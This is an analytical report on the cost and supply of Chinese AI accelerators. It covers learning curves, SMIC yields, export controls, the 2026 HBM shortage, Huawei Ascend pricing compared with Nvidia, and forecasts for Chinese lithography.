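The frontier producer's total of 0.28 matches the long-run trend in computation per dollar. The expanding producer gains on the frontier producer, but only by raising its cumulative output 33-fold in five years while improving its process and designs nearly as fast. The stalled producer's costs still fall every year, but more slowly than the frontier producer's, so its cost penalty almost doubles.

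Practice alone is a very slow way to catch up with a moving frontier. To match a yearly gain of 0.28 with no new nodes or designs, a producer on a 20% curve would have to multiply its cumulative output by about 2.4 every year. It would need a 74-fold increase over five years just to keep the penalty constant.

The condition is much easier to meet for the same-node penalty. If neither producer changes its process or designs, both values of m are zero. A leader that has already made millions of wafers can then add only a few per cent to its experience each year, and in that time a newcomer can double its small total several times.

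That advantage fades as the newcomer's total output grows. Unless its annual output keeps rising, g falls every year and the expanding case turns into the stalled one. Moving to a new node raises m but leaves much of the old experience behind, so a lagging producer cannot simply add the full benefit of a new node to the full benefit of its past experience.

Farmer and Lafond show how to estimate the chance that one technology becomes cheaper than another. If we adapt their method to the expanding case, and assume ten years of data on each producer and surprises typical of technologies improving this fast, there is a more than one-in-three chance that the penalty will be higher after five years than at the start. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because it treats the two producers' surprises as independent, whereas a memory shortage would raise costs for both.

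### Costs that practice cannot remove

Wright's law has no lower limit, so with enough output it predicts a cost close to zero. Real products have some costs that don't fall with experience. Farmer and Lafond note that coal power stations became considerably cheaper to build, while the inflation-adjusted price of coal, which the stations must keep buying, has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

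For a chipmaker without EUV, the corresponding costs include the extra exposures and etches, and the silicon needed for a less dense design. Yield gains also run out. According to Irwin and Klenow, the share of faulty memory chips could fall from 90% early in a product's life to under 10%. That raises the number of working chips per wafer ninefold, a gain that would take about ten doublings on a 20% curve.

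A simple correction adds a floor:

C = floor + (C1 − floor) × X^(−b)

Suppose a chip costs $3 at the start, of which practice can never remove $1.20, and the rest follows a 20% curve.

| Further doublings of output | Cost with no floor | Cost with a $1.20 floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 3 | $1.54 | $2.12 |
| 6 | $0.79 | $1.67 |
| 10 | $0.32 | $1.39 |

With the floor, the first doubling cuts the total cost by 12% and the tenth by only 3%.

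If the frontier producer could make the same chip for $1 and never improved, the lagging producer's penalty would settle just above 1.2. But the penalty eventually rises again if the frontier producer keeps improving. Near the cost floor, more practice barely lowers the lagging producer's costs, so it can keep up only by changing its process or designs to lower the floor.

### Practice, scale or research?

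Some savings attributed to cumulative output may have other causes. Large factories spread fixed costs over more wafers, and growing industries spend more on research. Nagy and colleagues tested a law in which cost depends only on annual output, so that all savings come from scale. It forecast less accurately than Wright's law over short periods, which suggests that past production matters too, but it was nearly as accurate overall. Lafond and colleagues cite research that found costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

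If a constrained state's factories are full and it cannot buy more lithography scanners, savings from scale stop as soon as output stops growing. Savings from practice continue, though they shrink each year. Research could keep lowering costs without more output, but only if the state can pay for it and has engineers to spare. Hatch and Mowery found that yields rise through deliberate engineering work, which suggests that practice and research are hard to separate inside a factory.

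The catching-up condition still holds as arithmetic, since it only compares two rates of cost reduction. But all this casts doubt on using a value of b estimated from past data to predict how much a planned increase in output will save.

### Learning under export controls

Most published learning rates come from a period when chipmakers could buy foreign tools, hire foreign engineers and license foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They also warn that learning across borders depends on companies, which can choose to cut countries off.

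Their estimates give a rough idea of the cost. Consider a foundry that learns nothing from other countries' output on its node, and ignore what it knows from other nodes. Its cost, relative to that of an otherwise identical foundry with normal access, depends on how much more the rest of the world has made:

| Rest of the world's output ÷ foundry's own output | Cost relative to normal access |
|---|---|
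| 1 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.1 |

Isolation therefore raises costs most for a newcomer with little output of its own. SMIC's position is less extreme than the one assumed in the table, because it bought foreign machines before the controls tightened and already had experience on older nodes. A foundry that is completely cut off also starts with higher costs, which its own early output then brings down faster. A steep fall in SMIC's costs could mean that it was relearning what others already knew, and would not by itself show that it learned unusually well.

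Controls may also make companies learn faster by leaving them no foreign supplier to fall back on. Chinese chip designers that once ordered from TSMC now have a strong reason to help SMIC improve. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese memory chip companies learned no faster than others from the same amount of output, although some analysts in the 1980s had attributed Japan's success in memory chips to faster learning, helped by government-sponsored research.

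By this condition, the stalled producer above could hold its penalty at 3 through practice alone only if its learning rate rose from 20% to 41%, well above any rate in Irwin and Klenow's table. If pressure led to better processes and designs instead, m would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.18 a year, enough for those improvements alone to double the producer's computation per dollar in just under four years.

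## Memory shortages and the difference between cost and price

SMIC can make logic dies more cheaply as it gains experience, but developers buy whole accelerators, which also contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese manufacturers are short of HBM in 2026. Between July and September, Huawei raised the quoted price of its best AI chip by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive. A forecast based only on the cost of dies would not have predicted this increase.

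### How the scarcest part sets the price

An accelerator needs dies, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, so the part that runs out first determines how many a company can make. Suppose Huawei has enough working dies for 600,000 accelerators a year but enough HBM for only 300,000. If SMIC doubles its yield, Huawei has dies for 1.2 million accelerators but can still make only 300,000. Buyers want as many as before, so Huawei has no reason to cut its price, and the money saved on dies becomes profit. If the supply of HBM doubled instead, Huawei could make twice as many accelerators and might have to lower its price to sell them all.

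The price a developer pays for an accelerator can differ greatly from the cost of making it. Production cost is what the manufacturer spends on wafers, memory, packaging, labour and machines. The seller's margin is the price minus that cost, and a subsidy lets the seller accept a smaller margin or even a loss. The scarcity price is the price at which demand falls to match a limited supply. It can be far above production cost, and whoever controls the scarce part collects the difference.

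One company's margin is part of the next company's cost. If a memory maker spends $3,000 making the HBM for one accelerator and a smuggler sells that HBM to Huawei for $9,000, Huawei's cost is $9,000. The memory maker can lower the $3,000 as it gains production experience, but the other $6,000 depends on the shortage. A Chinese memory maker that earned the $6,000 could spend it on new production lines, but China loses the money if it goes to foreign middlemen.

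### The price rises of September 2026

Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for its most advanced accelerator, the Ascend 950DT. That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, which implies an earlier price of about $25,000 to $31,000. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had made similar increases.

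The figures come from unnamed sources, and the 950DT was not yet on general sale, so its price was an indication given to customers rather than a recorded sale price. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* reports that Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper it had not published any news of price rises, which does not directly deny that it raised prices.

Huawei's other accelerators were already on sale, and their prices had risen too.

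| Accelerator | Memory | Earlier price in 2026 | September price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB at 4 TB/s | $25,000–31,000 (July) | Over $37,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB at 3.2 TB/s | About $13,400 (January) | Over $16,400 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s | About $8,900 (January) | Over $11,900 |

The 950PR and the 950DT have the same logic dies, but the 950DT sells for about three times as much. The $25,000 difference must come from memory, packaging and margin. Epoch AI assumes smuggled HBM costs $15 per gigabyte, which it calls very conservative. At that price, the 950DT's 144 GB would cost about $2,200, and even at five times that price, the memory would account for less than half the difference. More complex packaging may explain some of the rest, but Huawei is probably also charging what buyers will pay for a product it can make only in small numbers.

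Yield gains look small compared with these changes. At the wafer price assumed earlier, raising the yield of the 910C's dies from 20% to 70% would save about $1,250 per accelerator. The price of the 950DT rose by five to ten times that amount in two months.

Later reports do not give a newer price. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that Huawei and several other Chinese companies opened a 950DT cluster for foreign customers in November at a cost of 1 billion yuan. The number of accelerators is unknown, but at the September price, 1 billion yuan would buy fewer than 4,000, even if none of the money went to the building. ServerNews also cites a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, which would cost about $6 billion.

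### What a dollar buys

Before the September prices were known, Epoch AI compared the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, assuming prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. The B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers (FP4), compared with 2,000 trillion for the 950DT. It also moves twice as much data to and from memory each second. At the assumed prices, the B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

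At $37,255, the 950DT compares much less well. Each number below is the B300's performance per dollar divided by the Huawei accelerator's.

| Accelerator and price | B300 price | FP4 arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT at $20,000 | $40,000 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 950DT at $37,255 | $40,000 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 950DT at $37,255 | $46,000 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 950PR at $11,900 | $40,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
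| 910C at $16,400 | $40,000 | – | 1.0 |

The third row allows for a rise in Nvidia's own prices. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), the increase of more than 15% applies to systems shipped from early 2027, including those with Grace Blackwell chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, attributes it to the cost of memory. If the B300's price also rises by 15%, from roughly $40,000, it will cost about $46,000. A constant price is therefore reasonable for 2026 but probably too low for 2027.

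The 950DT is now the worst value of the three Huawei accelerators for both arithmetic and bandwidth. The 950PR provides three times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, and its slower memory matters less during prefill, the stage of serving in which the model reads the prompt. The older 910C lacks the newer low-precision formats but still matches the B300 on bandwidth per dollar. The price of the newest chip, the 950DT, therefore overstates how much more Chinese developers pay, provided they can get enough of the other two.

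All these ratios use rated speeds and leave out the extra servers and networking that slower accelerators need. Epoch AI expects the real gap to be wider because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier.

### How many accelerators Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up its sources of memory. The last column below applies the rated speed of each accelerator.

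| Source of memory | Accelerator | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory other than HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM made in China | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia produces an estimated 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei produces an estimated quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much computing capacity, or 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei. Almost 40% of Huawei's total depends on stockpiled and previously smuggled memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

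Chinese companies had bought about 13 million HBM stacks by the time the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, allowing for packages that failed. The remaining stockpile of 2.8 million stacks is enough for 350,000 910Cs with eight stacks each, of which 280,000 would work at a package yield of 80%. HBM smuggled in 2025 adds another 150,000.

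The smuggling estimates are much weaker. Epoch AI looked for unusual increases in the revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in smuggling, treated the excess as sales of restricted memory, and divided it by a price of $15 per gigabyte. But Reuters reports that HBM on China's grey market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, and Huawei's 2026 output would fall from 1.5 million accelerators to about 1.35 million. The distributors may have charged less than $45, though, with middlemen adding most of the markup later.

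ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, is the main supplier of Chinese HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei will get 75% of this memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, because other Chinese chip designers will want more. A smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies all of it to Huawei.

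Epoch AI assumes that wafer production reaches the stated rates only at the end of each year, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. These two timing assumptions matter most for 2026, and together they cut the estimated number of accelerators with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

Even 240,000 may be too high. With a five-month lag, memory wafers started after July 2026 go into accelerators finished in 2027. But CXMT began trial production of HBM3E only in August, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). Most of the 240,000 would therefore need HBM older than HBM3E, or memory from XMC. Leaving out all 240,000 would lower Huawei's output only from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's.

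Epoch AI finds that if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2028, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the estimated ranges, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's share would rise from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

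The 1% figure counts only 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Adding the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too, brings the total to about 2% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Both figures leave out other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI puts Huawei at about 80% of China's AI computing output, so the national total for 2026, including chips that use stockpiled or smuggled memory, would be just under 5% of Nvidia's.

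Other counts of Huawei's accelerators are close to these. The market research firm IDC puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at 812,000, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展*, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. For 2026, Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, while 腾讯科技 expects that one unnamed Chinese company may ship more than a million. These counts support the number of units but not the mix of chips. If Huawei made 1.5 million 950s and no 910Cs, its output would be about 760,000 H100-equivalents instead of 880,000.

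### Is memory the only bottleneck?

If HBM were the only thing in short supply, Huawei could use its spare logic dies to make more 950PRs. But the price of the 950PR has also risen by about a third since January, possibly because its memory is scarce too. Huawei describes that memory as a type of HBM, while Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. Ordinary memory has also become more expensive. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reports that memory costs have risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025.

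Advanced logic is another possible bottleneck. Huawei's Yu Chengdong has said that China's advanced manufacturing capacity cannot meet demand for both phone chips and AI chips, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). If so, a better yield at SMIC would be worth more than the earlier example suggests, because Huawei could make more 950PRs or phone chips from the same wafers. Epoch AI recognises that logic or packaging could run out before HBM, which would make its figures for later years upper limits.

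HBM is still the tightest constraint on the 950DT. The chip needs memory that can deliver 4 TB/s, which neither LPDDR nor the older stacks in the stockpile can provide, so more logic dies cannot make up for a shortage of HBM.

### Could CXMT's learning end the shortage?

CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Its yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT had sent customers a standard version and a revised one meant to raise the yield.

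HBM is a stack of memory dies connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires, so CXMT can lose product both when it makes the dies and when it stacks them. HardverFokusz.hu gives yields of 30% for the first stage and 70% for the second. Its wording is confused, but multiplying the two gives an overall yield of 21%, which fits the lower end of the range in Reuters. If these figures are right, most of the losses occur in making the dies. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield only to 30%, while doubling the die yield would raise it to 42%.

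Taller stacks would make the second stage harder. If CXMT completes 70% of its eight-layer stacks and each layer is equally likely to fail, it would complete only 59% of twelve-layer stacks. This is one reason to expect that early 950DTs will have less memory than the advertised 144 GB. Epoch AI assumes 96 GB, which four eight-layer stacks can supply.

The earlier evidence allows only rough estimates of how quickly CXMT can improve. At the average rates that Leachman and Berglund found in factories around 2000, its losses would fall from 75% to SK Hynix's 30% in about 14 to 22 months. At the slower rate implied by the reports on SMIC, this would take nearly three years. However, those factories made single dies, and CXMT also has to learn how to stack them.

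The second answer comes from the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. Under SemiAnalysis's forecast, CXMT's cumulative output of HBM wafers would grow about eightfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. That is three doublings, which would cut its unit cost by about half. If all of the saving came from yield, a yield of 25% would rise to about 49%, still well below SK Hynix's current level.

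Doubling the yield would double the usable memory from each wafer. Over the same two years, CXMT would also use more than three times as many wafers a month, so its output of usable HBM would rise more than sixfold. More of that increase would come from new production lines than from learning. CXMT also has to divert those wafers from ordinary memory, which now sells at unusually high prices.

This would relieve part of the shortage. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* also reports that CXMT's HBM3E could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI processors. But Epoch AI's estimate of 1% for 2028 already allows for better yields and many more wafers, so CXMT would have to exceed those assumptions to raise Huawei's share. Timing is another risk. HardverFokusz.hu expects mass production by the end of 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk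 production of HBM3E memory* puts it in 2027, which fits better with the limited start Reuters describes.

Epoch AI also considered a much faster expansion, in which all Chinese memory makers together start 18 times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei might then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to have a similar effect. Smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's.

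HBM prices in China could fall before the country makes enough for all its chip designers. CXMT's HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign HBM, but Chinese buyers now pay several times the foreign price on the grey market, so CXMT could undercut the smugglers and still make a profit. That helps explain why it would start production even though it has to discard or rework most of its output. Prices outside China may stay high, since Micron expects memory to remain scarce beyond 2027, according to 观察者网.

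### Nvidia's margins and Chinese subsidies

These price comparisons may be a poor guide to costs, because Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make and the Chinese government supports its own producers. Suppose that a B300 costs Nvidia $10,000 to make and a 950DT costs Huawei $15,000. These invented figures show how much the answer depends on whether we compare prices or production costs.

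| Comparison, for the same FP4 arithmetic | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production cost with Nvidia's production cost | 10 |
| Huawei's September price with Nvidia's price | 6.3 |
| Huawei's production cost with Nvidia's price | 2.5 |

On these figures, the penalty is larger in production costs than in prices, so Nvidia's margin hides part of the real difference in efficiency. But American developers have to pay that margin, which helps Chinese developers compete. If Huawei sold its accelerators at cost, a Chinese developer would pay only 2.5 times as much as an American one for the same arithmetic. A shortage of memory makes that unlikely, because Huawei can sell everything it makes at a much higher price.

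Subsidies could reduce the penalty further, and China could afford them. Either version of the Ascend 950 would match the FP4 arithmetic per dollar of a $40,000 B300 if buyers paid about $5,900 for it. At September prices, that would require a subsidy of about $31,300 on each 950DT and $6,000 on each 950PR. Subsidizing all the chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would cost about $14.5 billion. The $41 billion government fund reported in 2023 could cover almost three years of subsidies at that rate.

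The objection is therefore right that the purchase price alone need not hold back a rich state. The state could afford the subsidy largely because there are so few accelerators to subsidise. If it gave the money to buyers while memory was still scarce, they would bid against each other for the same accelerators, and much of the subsidy would go to Huawei and its memory suppliers. Subsidising CXMT's factories would take longer to lower prices, but it would let Huawei make more accelerators.

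## Will the hardware penalty shrink by 2030?

The memory shortage may end before 2030, but the hardware penalty will shrink only if computation gets cheaper faster in China than for the leading producers. The same-node penalty will very probably shrink, because SMIC can still improve its yields a lot. The frontier penalty is much less certain. A simple forecast puts it at 3.4 in 2026 and between 1.8 and 7.4 in 2030, and SMIC's yields have almost no effect on where it falls in that range.

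### The case that it will shrink

Optimists can point out that yields are low and have room to rise, output is growing fast, process knowledge is spreading to other Chinese factories, and China is strong in packaging.

SMIC's yields can rise, but that would save little relative to the price of an accelerator. At $14,000 a wafer, a die yield of 35% and a package yield of 80%, the two logic dies in a working Ascend 950 cost about $690. If SMIC matched the 73% die yield that TSMC would probably achieve on dies of that size, the two dies would cost about $330. The difference is less than 2% of the price of a $20,000 accelerator. Higher yields matter more for the number of accelerators Huawei can make, but only if it has enough memory for them.

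Output is also growing. According to 腾讯科技, the market research firm IDC counted about 1.65 million Chinese-made accelerators in 2025, or 41% of all those shipped in China. But experience lowers costs with each doubling of cumulative output, and each doubling takes more production than the last. If SMIC has made 1.2 million advanced wafers by the end of 2026 and then makes 60,000 a month, it will have made about 4.1 million by the end of 2030, which is fewer than two doublings. Irwin and Klenow found that the cost of memory chips fell by 20% per doubling. At that rate, SMIC's costs would fall by a third. At the 4.5% that Goldberg and colleagues found for a foundry's own output on one node, they would fall by only 8%.

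SMIC could learn faster by building more lines, but it needs lithography machines for them. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). For 7 nm chips, SMIC needs immersion machines, which hold water under the lens. Dutch controls still allow Chinese factories to import one older immersion model, but the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is intended to stop those imports.

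The knowledge SMIC shares by licensing to Hua Hong will probably do more to expand capacity than to speed up learning. Ahmad and Wagner argue that sanctions on SMIC alone become less effective once other factories know how to make the chips, and they name Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon as likely beneficiaries. However, Irwin and Klenow found that companies learn much less from each wafer a rival makes than from each one they make themselves.

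Packaging is the most promising of these advantages. Epoch AI notes that JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have spent decades packaging chips for the world market. The memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, which directly fuses the copper pads on two pieces of silicon. US controls do not cover most of the necessary machines, and Chinese companies seem to be buying them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

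But packaging does not make silicon cheaper. A package with twice as many dies can do twice as much work, but it also needs twice as much silicon, usually more memory, and more connections that can fail. TSMC is also improving its packaging. Its largest packages in 2026 cover 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and it plans to reach 14 times that area by 2028.

### Huawei's roadmap of September 2026

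On 17 September 2026 Huawei moved up the schedule for its next accelerator, the Ascend 960. The 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Speeds below are in petaflops (millions of billions of operations a second) on 4-bit numbers.

| Accelerator | Planned date | Speed | Source of the speed |
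|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 2 | Huawei |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 4 | Huawei |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8 | Huawei |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 16 | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | – | Not announced |

The 960's speed comes from 李 (2026), *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*, and the 970's from Converge Digest's account of Huawei's 2025 roadmap. Huawei says only that the 980 will continue the doubling.

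*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the best Western chip's speed advantage over the best Chinese one narrowed from about ten times in 2018 to three times in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the gap at almost seven times, because Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops. Some of this widening comes from a change of measure. The earlier figures are for 16-bit numbers and the new one is for 4-bit numbers, which the B300 processes more than five times as fast as 16-bit ones.

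Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, based on Nvidia's next chip, the 35-petaflop Rubin, and Huawei's Ascend 950. A 70-petaflop Rubin Ultra would have the same lead over the Ascend 960, but Epoch AI's median estimate for the Rubin Ultra is now 38 petaflops. Epoch AI made this forecast when Huawei still planned to launch the 960 at the end of 2027. Rubin's lead over a 960DT is only about ninefold. The larger figure may still describe most of 2027, because chips take time to reach customers' data centres after they are ready. 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026), citing 中国基金报, reports that the 960 supernodes, which link thousands of accelerators into one system, go on sale in the third and fourth quarters.

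Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei's 970 should come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived. At 2 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, the 960DT only matches Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The earlier launch therefore shortens a lag that would otherwise have exceeded four years, but the lag remains roughly the same size.

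Other parts of the plan are less impressive. Epoch AI's summary of the earlier roadmap lists 15,488 accelerators in a 960 supernode, but the version Huawei announced in September has 4,096. That supernode has up to 1 petabyte of HBM, or about 250 GB per accelerator, compared with 144 GB in the 950DT. The 960 is twice as fast as the 950DT but needs about 1.7 times as much memory. If HBM limits production, each gigabyte will support only about 15% more computation.

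Huawei admitted at the event that it cannot meet even current demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that the company raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, somewhat more than the increase Reuters reported.

Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan argues in the same story that peak speed per chip overstates the gap, because Huawei is improving its packaging, optical networks and software. Huawei says its new connections raise utilisation in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators from 20% to 35%, which would cut the cost of useful computation by 43% if the cluster's price stayed the same. 财经网 reports a larger gain, a factor of 2.75, but from a simulation that used clusters of eight-chip servers as the baseline. Nvidia already links 72 chips in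 one rack, so neither figure shows that Huawei is gaining on its main rival. Still, AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has already shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, its large systems, to over 370 customers.

### The case that it will persist

Pessimists reply that yield gains run out, the extra DUV steps remain, the frontier keeps moving and memory will stay scarce.

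The limits on yield and DUV processing set a minimum cost for N+3 chips. SMIC could make better use of each wafer with a denser process, but that would require even more manufacturing steps. Ahmad and Wagner estimated what SMIC's next two processes could achieve without EUV.

| SMIC process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis | Comparable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 113.4 | Measured | TSMC N6 |
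| N+4 | 137.8 | Estimated | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 | 163.6 | Estimated | Intel 18A, in its faster version |

For N+4, SMIC would have to shrink the height of standard cells from 228 nm to 198 nm, reduce the spacing between transistor gates from 57 nm to 54 nm, and use quadruple patterning on one or two more metal layers. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect the whole step to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would also move power wiring and some contacts to the back of the wafer, which requires thinning the wafer and aligning features on both sides. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+5 would reach its density through a much more expensive process than the leading producers use.

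N+4 would therefore contribute little to the doubling in speed that Huawei plans for each Ascend generation, and most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. The roadmap is easier to believe because it does not depend on a new process, but the extra silicon will make each new accelerator more expensive to produce.

The claim about the moving frontier is the strongest. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, has 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice as many as N+3. TSMC plans to bring a 1.6 nm-class process into production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's density lead to stay at about twofold. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of logic. Together, the two layers would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, almost four times as many as N+4.

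Memory is the weakest part of the pessimistic case after 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese producers supply to Huawei, but expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computation per gigabyte rises from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. More memory would let Huawei make many more accelerators, but slow logic would then become the main limit on its total computing capacity.

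### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's answer to the density problem is LogicFolding, which splits a block of circuits between two dies and bonds the dies face to face. Signals can then cross the bond instead of travelling along the surface of one large die. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, so shorter paths allow a higher clock speed. Shorter paths also need fewer buffers, the small circuits that boost a signal along a long wire, and this saves area and power.

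According to Epoch AI, Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip has 54% more transistors for its footprint, uses 41% less power and runs at a 13% higher peak clock speed. Users cannot get the full power saving and the higher clock speed at the same time, because Huawei measured the saving with the chip slowed from 2.75 to 2.5 GHz and run at a lower voltage, and the higher speed at full voltage.

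Stacking untested dies also makes defects more expensive, because every die in the stack has to work. At the defect density that Epoch AI assumes for SMIC, the Poisson formula gives these yields before any bonding failures:

| Die | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| Largest possible, about 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

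Stacking two untested 400 mm² dies loses about as much silicon to defects as making one 800 mm² die, because the total area is the same. Testing the dies before stacking them avoids most of this loss.

Heat is another obstacle, because stacking makes the inner layer harder to cool and an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Huawei therefore plans to practise on several generations of phone chips before first using folding in an Ascend in 2030. US controls should not stop Huawei from making two layers, but they cover some of the machines that help raise yields or connect three or more layers.

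Huawei's target for 2031 is a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Huawei counts all the transistors above a given area of the package, which makes any stacked chip look denser. Ahmad and Wagner converted the roadmap to a standard measure and got 215 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 and 295 million in 2031. Counted the same way, AMD's MI450X, a stacked accelerator made by TSMC, would have 460 million in 2026. LogicFolding could greatly improve Huawei's chips, but its competitors can stack denser dies and will do so earlier.

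### Chinese lithography machines

Machines made in China could remove the constraint. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the prototype produces 15 watts and that power and long-term stability remain major problems.

The company promises a commercial product in three to five years, but a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a professor at Hanyang University who specialises in EUV, thinks the announcement may be meant to persuade the US and its allies that their controls are pointless. He says a Chinese DUV machine caused excitement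 a few years ago, but he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

China also has a prototype of a complete EUV machine, but it has produced no chips (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares the programme to ASML's in that year. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and commercial production using EUV began in 2019. If China is now where ASML was in 2004 and moves at the same speed, it would reach commercial production in 2041. At twice the speed, it would get there in about 2034.

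Low and colleagues use ASML's history more systematically and recommend the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast. China could be faster because it can copy a design that is known to work and has generous state support. But ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, and each machine has more than 100,000 components. Most of the apparent disagreement between forecasts comes from different definitions of success:

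| Forecaster | Date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex | 2029–2031 | Commercial light source |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | By 2030 | Pre-commercial EUV machine |
| ASML's chief executive, in 2024 | 10–15 years behind | China's general position |
| Experts quoted by Jo | Not within a decade | Viable EUV machine |
| Low and colleagues | Late 2030s | Large-scale commercial use |

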